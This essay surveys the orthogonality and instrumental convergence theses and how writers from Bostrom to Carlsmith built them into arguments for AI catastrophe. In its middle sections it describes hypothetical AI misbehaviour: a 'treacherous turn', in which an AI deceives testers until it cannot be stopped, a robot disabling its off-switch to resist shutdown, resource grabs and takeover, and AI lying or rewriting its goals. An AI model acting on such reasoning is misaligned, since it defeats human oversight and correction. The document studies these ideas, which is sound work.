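Impatience might also seem to limit expansion. Suppose an agent values anything it gets a century from now half as much as the same thing today, and halves that value again for each further century. It cannot expand faster than light, so its territory grows much more slowly than its interest in the distant future shrinks. One might expect that sending out another probe would eventually stop being worthwhile.

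Bostrom argued that it would not, because the agent discounts the resources spent on a later probe as well as the benefit. Suppose each probe uses one unit of resources at launch and brings in three units a century later. From today's point of view, the agent's calculation is as follows.

| Launch date | Cost | Benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| In one century | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
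| In ten centuries | 0.00098 | 0.00146 | 0.00049 |

The net gain from each probe becomes tiny, but the benefit is always one and a half times the cost, so if the first probe is worth launching, all the later ones are too.

This works only if the delay between launching a probe and benefiting from it stays about the same. It could if each new probe left from the edge of the agent's territory and used resources that earlier probes had gathered nearby. If every probe had to leave from the home planet, the journeys would get longer. Once the delay reached two centuries, the three units would be worth only 0.75 at launch, less than the resources used to send the probe, and the agent would stop sending them.

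Discounting can also prevent expansion from starting. If even the nearest resources took two centuries to arrive, no probe would be worth launching. Bostrom similarly listed a very high discount rate among the reasons a singleton might not invest in a technology.

### How much depends on having no rivals?

The claim that an agent would keep acquiring resources until it had used up everything within reach is much stronger than the claim that resources are often useful. Bostrom made the stronger claim about a superintelligent singleton. He thought that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead it to send probes in all directions and build a growing sphere of infrastructure, until the expansion of the universe carried the remaining galaxies out of reach.

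The idea of a singleton is broader than this example suggests. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and control the main features of its territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one, but called the question open.

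Most of the exceptions disappear for a singleton, because it has no rivals. Nobody can punish it for taking resources, so the drawbacks that would stop the 32-paperclip agent may be negligible. It does not need to change its goals to win anyone's trust, and no other agent has already claimed the resources.

Bostrom made much more cautious claims about other agents. An agent may find that gathering more resources isn't worth the effort if it lacks easy space travel, has no means of turning raw matter into something useful, or competes with others of similar power. He wrote that the possible existence of other superintelligences complicates an agent's reasons in ways nobody fully understood, and that this might be an important qualification to his examples. Even an agent with no apparent rivals might suspect that it was living in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and behave accordingly.

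He also warned that knowing an agent's instrumental reasons does not make its actions easy to predict. One might be confident that a superintelligence would seek more energy but have no idea how, especially if it discovered physical effects unknown to humans.

Bostrom is less careful about rivals in the paper's conclusion. He writes that an agent whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would have reason "in many situations" to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, eliminate threats to itself. He does not repeat that his main argument for unlimited acquisition was about a singleton. A machine that people can still switch off is not a singleton. It would first have to overcome their resistance or persuade them to give up control, and it could fail.

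## How were the two theses joined into an argument for catastrophe?

To turn the two theses into an argument for catastrophe, one also needs a reason to expect a machine too powerful to stop, and a reason to expect it to have a harmful goal. Between 2010 and 2014 several writers put these pieces together, and most later versions rearrange the same parts:

1. People can build a superintelligence, and at some point they probably will.
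2. Once it exists, they will find it very hard to stop.
3. A superintelligence can have a final goal that gives no weight to human welfare.
4. Its makers could easily give it such a goal by mistake.
5. With most such goals, it would have reason to take resources and remove threats.
6. People need those resources to live, and might try to switch the machine off.
7. Therefore, there is a serious possibility that a superintelligence would kill everyone or permanently take control of the future.

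The two theses cover less of this than their fame suggests.

| Premise | Do the theses supply it? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is coming | No | Evidence about progress in AI |
| It would be hard to stop | No | Very fast progress, or a decisive lead over everyone else |
| Its goal need not be humane | Yes, orthogonality (possibility version) | Only the defence of that thesis |
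| A bad goal is likely enough to worry about | No | Evidence about how developers give AI systems goals |
| It would take resources and remove threats | Partly, instrumental convergence | A reason to think it would act on these incentives despite the risks and its other goals |
| People would be in the way | No | Little, since few people dispute it |

### The first versions, 2010 to 2013

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) was a short summary of the case made by the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It traced the danger to scarce resources, not to resentment. A superintelligence with access to data networks and robots could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If another use of that energy served its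 goals better than keeping people alive, people would be unlikely to survive.

They also argued that the machine might become powerful too quickly for anyone to respond. If software is the main obstacle to advanced AI, then by the time somebody writes the right program, there may be enough cheap hardware to run many fast copies of it. They admitted that progress could slow once the AI had made the easiest improvements to itself.

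The summary gives much less support for the premise about bad goals. Its main example is an AI that developed under evolutionary pressure and would put reproduction ahead of supporting humans. That is a reason not to breed AI systems this way, but it is weak evidence about systems that people design or train for a purpose.

The philosopher David Chalmers brought the subject to an academic audience the same year with *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). He divided the path to superintelligence into three steps: human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any human, and AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half.

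Each step held only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build something more intelligent. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, such as a decision not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

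Chalmers wrote that if a powerful enough AI had the wrong values, people could expect disaster by their own standards. Even if the AI valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, he did not expect humans to survive in the long run. He did not estimate how likely an AI was to have the wrong values. He suggested that an AI based on a digital copy of a human brain might avoid the problem, since it would probably share basic human values.

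The economist Robin Hanson argued that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers replied that an AI far more powerful than people, with very different values, would have little reason to obey their laws. His reply holds only if the AI is that powerful. If people or other AI systems could still enforce the law, an AI with odd values might be no more dangerous than a company that cares only about profit.

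#### Why goals might be hard to set

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) asked why well-meaning designers might fail. They imagined an unstoppable genie that asks for a set of moral principles, goes away for fifty years, and returns to enforce them exactly throughout the universe. They then considered what would happen if the genie were given some well-known moral theories.

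- If the principle is to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with tiny minds, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible.
- If it is to minimise suffering, the genie painlessly kills everyone.
- If it is to satisfy as many human desires as possible, the genie rewires people so that all they want is to lie quietly on the ground.

Muehlhauser and Helm called this a "Golem Genie", after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. They expected a superintelligence to share the genie's two properties, enormous power and complete literalness. They argued that it would be literal because common sense is a product of human evolution, and an artificial mind need not have it. But this shows only that a superintelligence could lack common sense. One that understood what people meant, and had the goal of doing what they meant, would not behave like the genie.

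In 2013, Yudkowsky combined most of the pieces in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*. Two of the five were orthogonality and instrumental convergence. The other three were intended to fill the gaps:

- **Intelligence explosion.** A sufficiently smart AI could quickly make itself much smarter, for example by improving its own algorithms or by buying or stealing computing time.
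- **Complexity of value.** Even an idealised description of what humans want would be long, with no short formula to replace it.
- **Fragility of value.** A goal that is 90% right may achieve almost nothing people care about, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number does not reach someone who is 90% similar to the right person.

Yudkowsky illustrated the fragility of value by imagining an alien species that shares almost all human values but is much harder to bore. It might spend most of its computing power replaying a single wonderful experience with tiny variations.

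The complexity thesis is meant to show that a superintelligence would not acquire good values by luck. If human values took only 1,000 bits to describe, a random string of 1,000 bits would match them about once in 10^301 tries. But developers do not choose goals at random. A photograph of a face may take millions of bits to describe, yet a camera records it instantly because the information comes from the face. Yudkowsky similarly proposed that an AI study people to work out what they would want on reflection, instead of following its programmers' list of good ideas. He expected this to be possible but to take much more work, so a careless project might finish first.

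### Bostrom's 2014 version

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the argument its best-known form. He combined the two theses with the claim that the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it form a singleton and shape the future as it liked. He then pointed out that humans are made of useful atoms and depend on many more resources nearby. The first superintelligence might therefore have both the power and a reason to do things that would cause human extinction.

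When he combined these claims, Bostrom wrote that such a machine "could easily have non-anthropomorphic final goals", or goals unlike those of humans. "Easily" makes this the likelihood version of orthogonality, which rests on his separate claim that simple goals would probably be easier to program than humane ones. Readers could miss how much depended on that claim. In an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, orthogonality is the claim that cognitive abilities are "largely independent" of final goals, and it directly supports the conclusion that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in one sense to predict superintelligence and in another to invoke orthogonality.

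#### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argued that developers might not catch a bad goal by testing an AI before release, because an AI with such a goal would have a reason to pass the tests. If it behaved badly while it was weak, people would switch it off or change it, so it would do better to cooperate until nobody could stop it. The 2010 summary had already mentioned this possibility in a sentence. Bostrom named it the "treacherous turn" and explained why experience might leave people unprepared for it.

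*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), an excerpt from the book, describes a future in which driverless trucks and military drones sometimes kill people by mistake. The accidents become rarer as engineers make the machines smarter. After years of such data, people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI, while those who warned of disaster have repeatedly been wrong. Researchers then build a much more general AI. It behaves well in a closed test environment, and better as they improve it, so they release it and it turns on them.

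The treacherous turn follows from instrumental convergence, but it need not begin with deception. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and charming and by making money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its early behaviour was not a pretence, since it had not yet thought of the electrodes.

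An AI might even accept being shut down. If it expected its makers to build a successor with a similar goal, it could malfunction in a way that made them wrongly confident about the next design.

If Bostrom is right, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose 10 out of every 100 AI systems that developers might build have dangerous goals, and every harmless system passes the test. If all ten dangerous systems fail, any system that passes is safe. If five of them hide their goals and pass, 5 of the 95 systems that pass are dangerous, or about 5%. If all ten hide their goals, a system that passes still has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so passing is no evidence of safety.

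The drawback of this reasoning is that no amount of good behaviour could completely refute it. Testing can still be useful, because an AI can hide its goal only if it understands its situation, cares about what happens after the test and is good at deception. Some earlier systems would presumably try to hide their goals and fail.

### What did Caplan accept?

Bryan Caplan's 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky was an early test of the argument on a sceptical outsider. Yudkowsky had reduced it to three premises and a conclusion, and asked Caplan which of them he denied. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, and accepted instrumental convergence with a single word. Yudkowsky's statement of convergence now included an AI hiding its real thoughts from its programmers and showing no disagreement until victory was nearly certain, so the treacherous turn had become part of the thesis Caplan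 accepted.

Caplan mainly disagreed with the premise that AI might become vastly more capable very quickly. He thought Hanson had won a long debate with Yudkowsky on the subject, and said he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived before his younger son was old enough to drive, which was ten years away. He also complained that Yudkowsky had called rapid progress a "possibility" instead of giving a probability and a date.

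Yudkowsky declined to name a year, and said nobody else had good knowledge of the timing either. Judging by his plans, he seemed to be working with a horizon of 8 to 40 years. His one testable claim was that he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still going on as normal two years after an AI could pass for human in a one-hour conversation that tested every ability such a conversation can test.

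Caplan expected governments to build dangerous AIs on purpose, but he found these no scarier than the dangerous governments that already exist. He even thought AI might make nuclear war less likely, because human error and passion have played such a large part in nuclear politics. One reader pointed out that his focus on AIs built to be dangerous fits poorly with his agreement about instrumental convergence. If a machine needs no malice to be dangerous, people could make a dangerous one by accident. Another noted that every large computer program has had bugs. These replies are fair, though bugs that crash a program are much more common than bugs that leave it highly capable and pursuing the wrong goal.

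So someone could accept both theses without being alarmed. Caplan was not alarmed because of his views on how fast AI would progress and how likely it was to have bad goals.

### Russell and the robot that fetches coffee

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell shifted the argument from machines with strange goals, such as making paperclips, to machines that do what people ask. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off because, as he put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Omohundro had made much the same point about his chess robot, but Russell's example shows more clearly that a harmless everyday request is enough to create this incentive.

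His example of a more powerful machine, which Thorstad quotes, is a superintelligence asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It reads the medical literature within hours and thinks of millions of compounds to test. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes his general point that people may, "perhaps inadvertently", give machines objectives that do not quite match their own.

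Russell traced the problem to giving a machine a fixed objective and letting it assume that the objective is complete. He proposed that machines should instead pursue what people want while remaining uncertain what that is, and treat people's behaviour as evidence about it. A simple calculation shows how this could affect whether a robot lets itself be switched off. Suppose the robot assigns a 70% chance to its plan being what its owner wants, which would be worth 10 points, and a 30% chance to the plan doing harm, which would lose 20. The owner knows which is true and will switch the robot off if the plan is harmful.

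- Disable the switch and go ahead: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- Leave the switch alone and let the owner decide: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone. If it were certain the plan was good, both options would score 10 and it would gain nothing by leaving the owner in control. The result also depends on the owner having good judgement, since an owner who often switched the robot off by mistake would give it a reason to interfere.

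Russell's argument still needs both theses. Orthogonality matters because a machine that reliably worked out the right goal for itself would not be misled by a badly worded request. Convergence explains why a machine given such a request would resist being switched off. But his reason for expecting bad goals is the more ordinary one that people are poor at saying everything they want.

### Carlsmith's six premises

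The most careful version of the argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk. It sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans.

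| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems will be possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some will seek power and do great damage; this will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power; and that will be an existential catastrophe | about 24% for the three together |

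The last figure, 24%, is inferred from Carlsmith's overall estimate of about 5% and is not his own. The probabilities of the first three premises multiply to 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 20.8%, and 24% of that is about 5%. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

Raising the probability of the premise about difficulty from 40% to 80% would double the total to about 10%. Carlsmith said he found this premise hard to judge. He thought that training that strongly punished visible attempts to gain power might help a lot, and that successful deception was possible but required a fairly specific set of incentives. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

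A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% estimate means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen, which seemed far too confident. Carlsmith knew that this method can produce numbers that are too low, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. One reader of Caplan's post, for example, gave even odds to each of Yudkowsky's four claims and got about 6%. Catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, so Carlsmith treated his total as a lower bound. He also admitted a possible bias in the other direction, since most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

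#### What he kept of the two theses

Carlsmith dropped the older argument's assumptions that AI systems maximise expected utility, that one of them improves itself very quickly, and that a single system takes over the world. In his version, many systems that each gain some power could together have the same effect.

Carlsmith kept instrumental convergence but narrowed it. In his version, people should by default expect a system to seek power in some circumstances if it is already misaligned and plans strategically in pursuit of a problematic objective. He called this an empirical claim and gave an example of how it could fail. An AI that runs an electrical grid is supposed to supply two towns, but in certain storms it sends power to only one. It is misaligned and might do serious harm, but it threatens humanity only if it also starts doing things like breaking into other computers to plan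 its deliveries better. Training might produce a system that never considers such plans. Carlsmith thought this would be excellent news but "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking something useful that it was able to notice.

Orthogonality plays a much smaller part, mainly at the last step, where an optimist could say that losing control to AI would be fine because all highly intelligent minds end up with good objectives. Carlsmith did not think machines would converge on an objective just because it was right. But he pointed out that Bostrom's thesis holds only "in principle", and that intelligence and goals could still be strongly correlated in practice, a point he had first heard from Chalmers.

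### Yudkowsky and Soares

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, is far more pessimistic. They mean the title almost literally, as a prediction about any superintelligence built with methods like today's. They argue that because companies train AI systems rather than write them line by line, nobody can choose exactly what such a system will want. They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favored humans who had more descendants, but humans went on to invent artificial sweeteners and contraception.

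This makes the argument depend mostly on the premise about bad goals. Yudkowsky and Soares use orthogonality only to deny that a superintelligence would correct its own goals, and convergence to explain why almost any unintended goal would be fatal to people. Carlsmith accepted something close to both points, but in 2022 he said only that he put the risk by 2070 at more than 10%. Their disagreement therefore comes from different judgements about how well training can shape a system's goals and whether people would notice and correct their mistakes in time, not from the two theses.

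### Did the early texts skip a step?

By 2019 some sympathetic readers thought the case for worrying about AI had changed without anyone quite acknowledging it. Carlsmith lists Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo, who both worked on AI risk, among those who suggested that the arguments had "shifted" or "drifted", though Ngo's views later changed. Carlsmith himself thought the basic idea had stayed fairly constant: powerful artificial agents with problematic objectives might have reason to disempower people, whether or not progress was sudden.

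The more specific complaint is that the early texts went from "a superintelligence could have a terrible goal" to "it probably would" with very little argument in between. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that even if nothing forces superintelligences to have similar motives, their motives could still be moderately or even very strongly correlated, as human motives are. Proving that paperclip maximisers are possible would not count against this.

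Defenders reply that orthogonality was never meant to prove that much. Arbital contrasts it with "inevitablist" views, such as the belief that a machine built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, find it stupid and come to value all sapient life. Anyone who holds that belief will see no need for safety work, and a single possible counterexample is enough to refute it. The history partly supports this defence. Yudkowsky recalled in a later discussion that people used to get stuck on the two theses, or on whether superintelligence was possible at all, and that funders and researchers had since moved on to other doubts.

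The defence works for Bostrom's 2012 definition, but less well for his "could easily" in 2014 or for the conclusion Yudkowsky put to Caplan, because both are about what is likely. The early writers tried to support the step with arguments about complexity of value, fragility and the genie. But those arguments mostly concerned goals drawn at random or instructions that a machine follows to the letter, and training an AI on human writing and human feedback involves neither.

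## Would a sufficiently intelligent agent see that its goal is wrong?

The argument for catastrophe assumes that a superintelligence with a bad goal would keep it. Many people expect the machine would instead notice the goal was bad and drop it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "Superintelligence is Benevolence" among the common objections to worrying about AI, along with the idea that such a capable machine would not make dumb mistakes.

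The point about dumb mistakes is easier to answer. A machine that misunderstood its makers would be making a mistake, but a paperclip maximiser could understand them perfectly and still have a different goal. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximiser is about to turn you into paperclips and lets you argue for your life. You could point out an error in its arithmetic if it had made one. Otherwise, you would have to persuade it that sparing you would eventually lead to more paperclips.

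The more serious objections hold that a better understanding of the world would change what the machine wants.

### What if there are moral facts?

If moral realists are right that there are objective moral facts, a superintelligence might discover them much as it discovers facts about physics, and then act on them. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this would require three things to be true. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

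- **Realism:** there is an objectively true morality.
- **Cognitivism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
- **Internalism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

If all three are true, even the possibility version of orthogonality fails for most goals, because no superintelligence could keep wanting paperclips unless making them happened to be morally good.

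Realism and internalism both have many supporters. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% towards externalism, the view that someone can judge an act to be right without being moved to do it. If answers to the two questions were independent, about 27% would hold both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

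Many internalists also hold only the weaker view that moral judgements move people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. Bostrom distinguishes intelligence from rationality. A machine could be very good at prediction and planning without being practically rational in these philosophers' sense, and their view would then not imply that it acts morally. Other internalists allow that a stronger motive can outweigh a moral one.

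Dung argues that even the strongest internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. He considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but do not care about it, such as a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives good advice. Strong internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, but deny that he sincerely judges anything to be wrong, perhaps because he uses the word "wrong" merely to report what other people call wrong. They can likewise accept that a superintelligence might say killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, but they would deny that it had made a genuine moral judgement.

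This reply works if internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Häggström's version is about what agents will do, so Dung's argument bears on it less directly. But if nobody can know a moral fact without being moved by it, intelligence alone may not be enough to know moral facts, and cognitivism becomes harder to defend. Someone who believes in the Tall Order has to explain why getting better at planning would give a machine moral knowledge that motivates it.

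#### Would a moral superintelligence spare us?

A sufficiently intelligent agent might not see that its goal is wrong. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if the true morality were to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence would then have a strong moral reason to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. Human brains are very inefficient at producing pleasure, so it would kill everyone. Bostrom suggested that designers who could still choose the machine's goal might compromise by letting it convert almost all of the accessible universe but keeping the Milky Way for people and other animals.

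Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but does not rule it out, so he treats it as lowering the risk from AI without removing it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. Someone who gives the Tall Order a 20% chance should then put the risk at 0.8 × 10% = 8%. To bring that estimate close to zero this way, one would have to be almost certain of three disputed philosophical claims, and also that humans should survive according to the true morality.

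### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way the argument for catastrophe fits together. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

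They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine beyond human control would need general intelligence, the broad kind people have, but much more of it. The claim that an intelligent machine could have any goal is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

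Müller and Cannon then try using "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout the argument. A generally intelligent agent can think about its goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as pointless and stop, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence could not do the same.

Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine with only instrumental intelligence would be dangerous. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human, but it has no information about the world beyond the board, not even what the pieces look like. Omohundro's chess robot is a threat only because it can also reason about things outside the game, such as its power supply. People can go further and question the goal itself. An adult playing chess with a small child might remember that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why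 a machine that can reason about electricity would not also ask whether winning matters.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who worry about AI expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that killing everyone would improve its chances, but they do not seem to expect it to think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

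#### Häggström's reply

Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He cannot think of any part of intelligence that would not help with some goal, so he sees no reason to distinguish general intelligence from instrumental intelligence.

He also distinguishes considering a thought from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any thought a person can, but part of being intelligent is rejecting false ideas, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether AlphaGo+++ would conclude that killing everyone has "negative utility" depends on what the phrase means. If it means fewer wins at Go, and killing everyone would not reduce the number of wins, the claim is false. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the program may well agree with the claim without changing what it does.

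The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the final goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. He later admitted that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal like maximising paperclips, which is part of what the critics deny.

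#### What remains of the objection

The line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary has a fairly clear basis. AlphaGo+++ has a reason to think about its power supply, because a power cut would stop it from winning, but it usually has no such reason to ask whether winning is worthwhile. Müller and Cannon say the orthogonality thesis rules out any link between intelligence and the *ability* to reflect on goals. As Dung points out, the thesis is compatible with a superintelligence that has this ability but might have no motive to use it, or to change its goal afterwards.

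They have not shown that the argument is invalid, but their human examples raise a real doubt about how AI systems will turn out. The reply works best for a machine with one clear goal, which gives it a standard for judging every alternative. A machine with several vague goals might have no such standard, and might change its goals as people do. Häggström accepts that nobody knows how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, and suggests that this may depend on how people design it. This is a problem for the likelihood version of orthogonality, but not for the possibility version.

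Müller and Cannon still think that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Do moral abilities come with intelligence?

Dung discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that learning to understand the world in general and learning to respond to what matters morally depend on each other. Railton cites evidence about the cognitive problems of psychopaths. If he is right, a machine might not be able to learn the first without the second, and removing its moral sensitivity might seriously damage its other abilities.

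That would count against the likelihood version of orthogonality. It would also count against the no-extra-cost version, since a paperclip maximiser would be harder to build than a machine that cared about people. It would not show that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible, and Railton does not claim that it is.

Dung replies that an agent can be able to recognise what matters morally without caring about it. A fraudster, for example, may be very good at sensing when someone is lonely and use that skill to take their money. Dung thinks that to refute orthogonality, critics would have to show that only agents with particular final goals can learn certain abilities. He points out that developers can train programs to get high scores in video games under many different scoring rules, including badly chosen ones that lead a program to go round in circles collecting points. But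 Railton's suggestion concerns broad intelligence, and a video game requires only a narrow kind. Dung leaves open whether developers could use equally varied rewards to train systems that handle a wide range of real-world tasks.

He also has to explain why people often seem to change their final goals. One answer is that people's final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they do not revise. This isn't very convincing, because it would mean that friendship, justice and religion are never final goals for anyone. His better answer is that AI systems may get their goals by a process separate from their reasoning, even if humans do not.

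### What if the goal stops making sense?

In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) examined four possible weaknesses in the two theses: moral realism, goals that refer to the agent itself, goals that depend on a mistaken picture of physics, and the messiness of human motives. He found the criticisms "far from conclusive", but thought they were a reason to be cautious about predicting what a superintelligence would do.

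Goals that refer to the agent itself weaken the orthogonality thesis the least, because Bostrom and Armstrong had already made exceptions for cases such as a superintelligence that wants to be stupid.

#### Goals and physics

The physicist Max Tegmark raised the harder problem of whether a goal will still be well defined once an agent understands physics better. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of souls that go to heaven. If the AI becomes convinced that there is no heaven, its goal does not determine what it should do next. It might do nothing, or look for the closest thing to heaven that exists.

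Paperclips are real, but the concept is vague. It is clear enough for people buying a box of them, but a machine that could arrange matter atom by atom would have to decide whether a paperclip still counts if it is too small to hold paper or lasts only a millionth of a second. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor suggests that paperclips seem most relevant to minds of roughly human intelligence and become a less natural category for more intelligent ones. She knows of no satisfactory general way to translate a goal from an old picture of the world into a new one.

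If some goals make sense only to an agent that misunderstands the world, then no superintelligence could keep them, and the possibility version of orthogonality has more exceptions than Bostrom listed. Translating other goals into an accurate view of the world might take extra work, which would count against the no-extra-difficulty version. But an AI that stops believing in heaven need not start caring about human welfare. Benevolent goals have the same problem. "Human" and "happy" are also vague, so a machine that started out wanting people to be happy might end up with a strange idea of what a person is.

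#### Human motives

Humans do not closely resemble agents with fixed final goals. They try out different ways of life, and other people can change their desires. Müller and Cannon take this flexibility as a sign of general intelligence. Häggström suggests it may instead come from confusion, since people do not clearly know what their final goals are, or even whether they have any. He compares a paperclip maximiser to a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for heroin.

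An addict can be resourceful in pursuing a goal that most people would think bad, but addicts are unusual and often wish they could stop. Humans are also the only example we have of general intelligence at this level, so other very capable minds could have similarly unsettled goals.

### Could an agent gain by changing its own goal?

An agent may also give up its goal for purely selfish reasons, like the AI in the earlier example that makes itself keep its promise to Alice. Miller and colleagues give a longer example, in which a paperclip maximiser that has just reached human-level intelligence realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe.

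The AI therefore rewrites its goal to give equal weight to making paperclips and to what its programmers want. Then it notices that everyone else still has reason to fear it, so it changes the weights to one third each for paperclips, what its programmers want and the flourishing of humanity. After reading about the treacherous turn, it realises that its programmers probably suspect it of pretending, so it rewrites its code to make its goal easier to check. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

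Each change in the story makes sense by the standard of the goal the AI had at the time. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that will usually have to hold before an agent makes such a change:

- It expects to do better by its old goal if it changes.
- It cares how other agents treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its goal.

These conditions do not always favour making oneself trustworthy. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if he cannot tell whether it is strong, he will only raid the nearby fields. Suppose the AI loses 2 points if the fields are raided and 10 if the castle is destroyed. If everyone knows the AI cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so if it says nothing, the attacker will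 know the castle is weak and destroy it. This happens half the time, so the AI loses 5 points on average. If everyone knows the AI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its announcements and raids the fields, so the AI loses only 2 points.

A series of sensible changes to a goal can also end badly for the original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both adopt the goal of making paperclips and thumbtacks, weighted equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

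| Choice | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score by the shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Adopt the new goal | 0 | 30 | 15 |

With these illustrative numbers, both allies give in. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips, although it agreed to every step. It could have avoided this if its first change had ruled out any later change that would be bad for paperclips. But the thumbtack maximiser might then have trusted it less.

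#### Which orthogonality thesis does this refute?

Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment, while in the weak version each combination is possible in at least one environment. This strong version is different from Yudkowsky's "strong form", the no-extra-difficulty version. They argue that their examples refute only the strong version. The published paper has the narrower title *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, and its abstract adds that nothing in the analysis weakens the case for worrying about AI.

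Even the strong version holds if "compatible" means only that an agent can exist for a while. The paperclip maximiser in the story existed before it changed its goal, so the examples count against goal-content integrity, not against orthogonality as Bostrom defined it. They also make the likelihood version harder to apply, because an AI's initial goal may be a poor predictor of its later goal.

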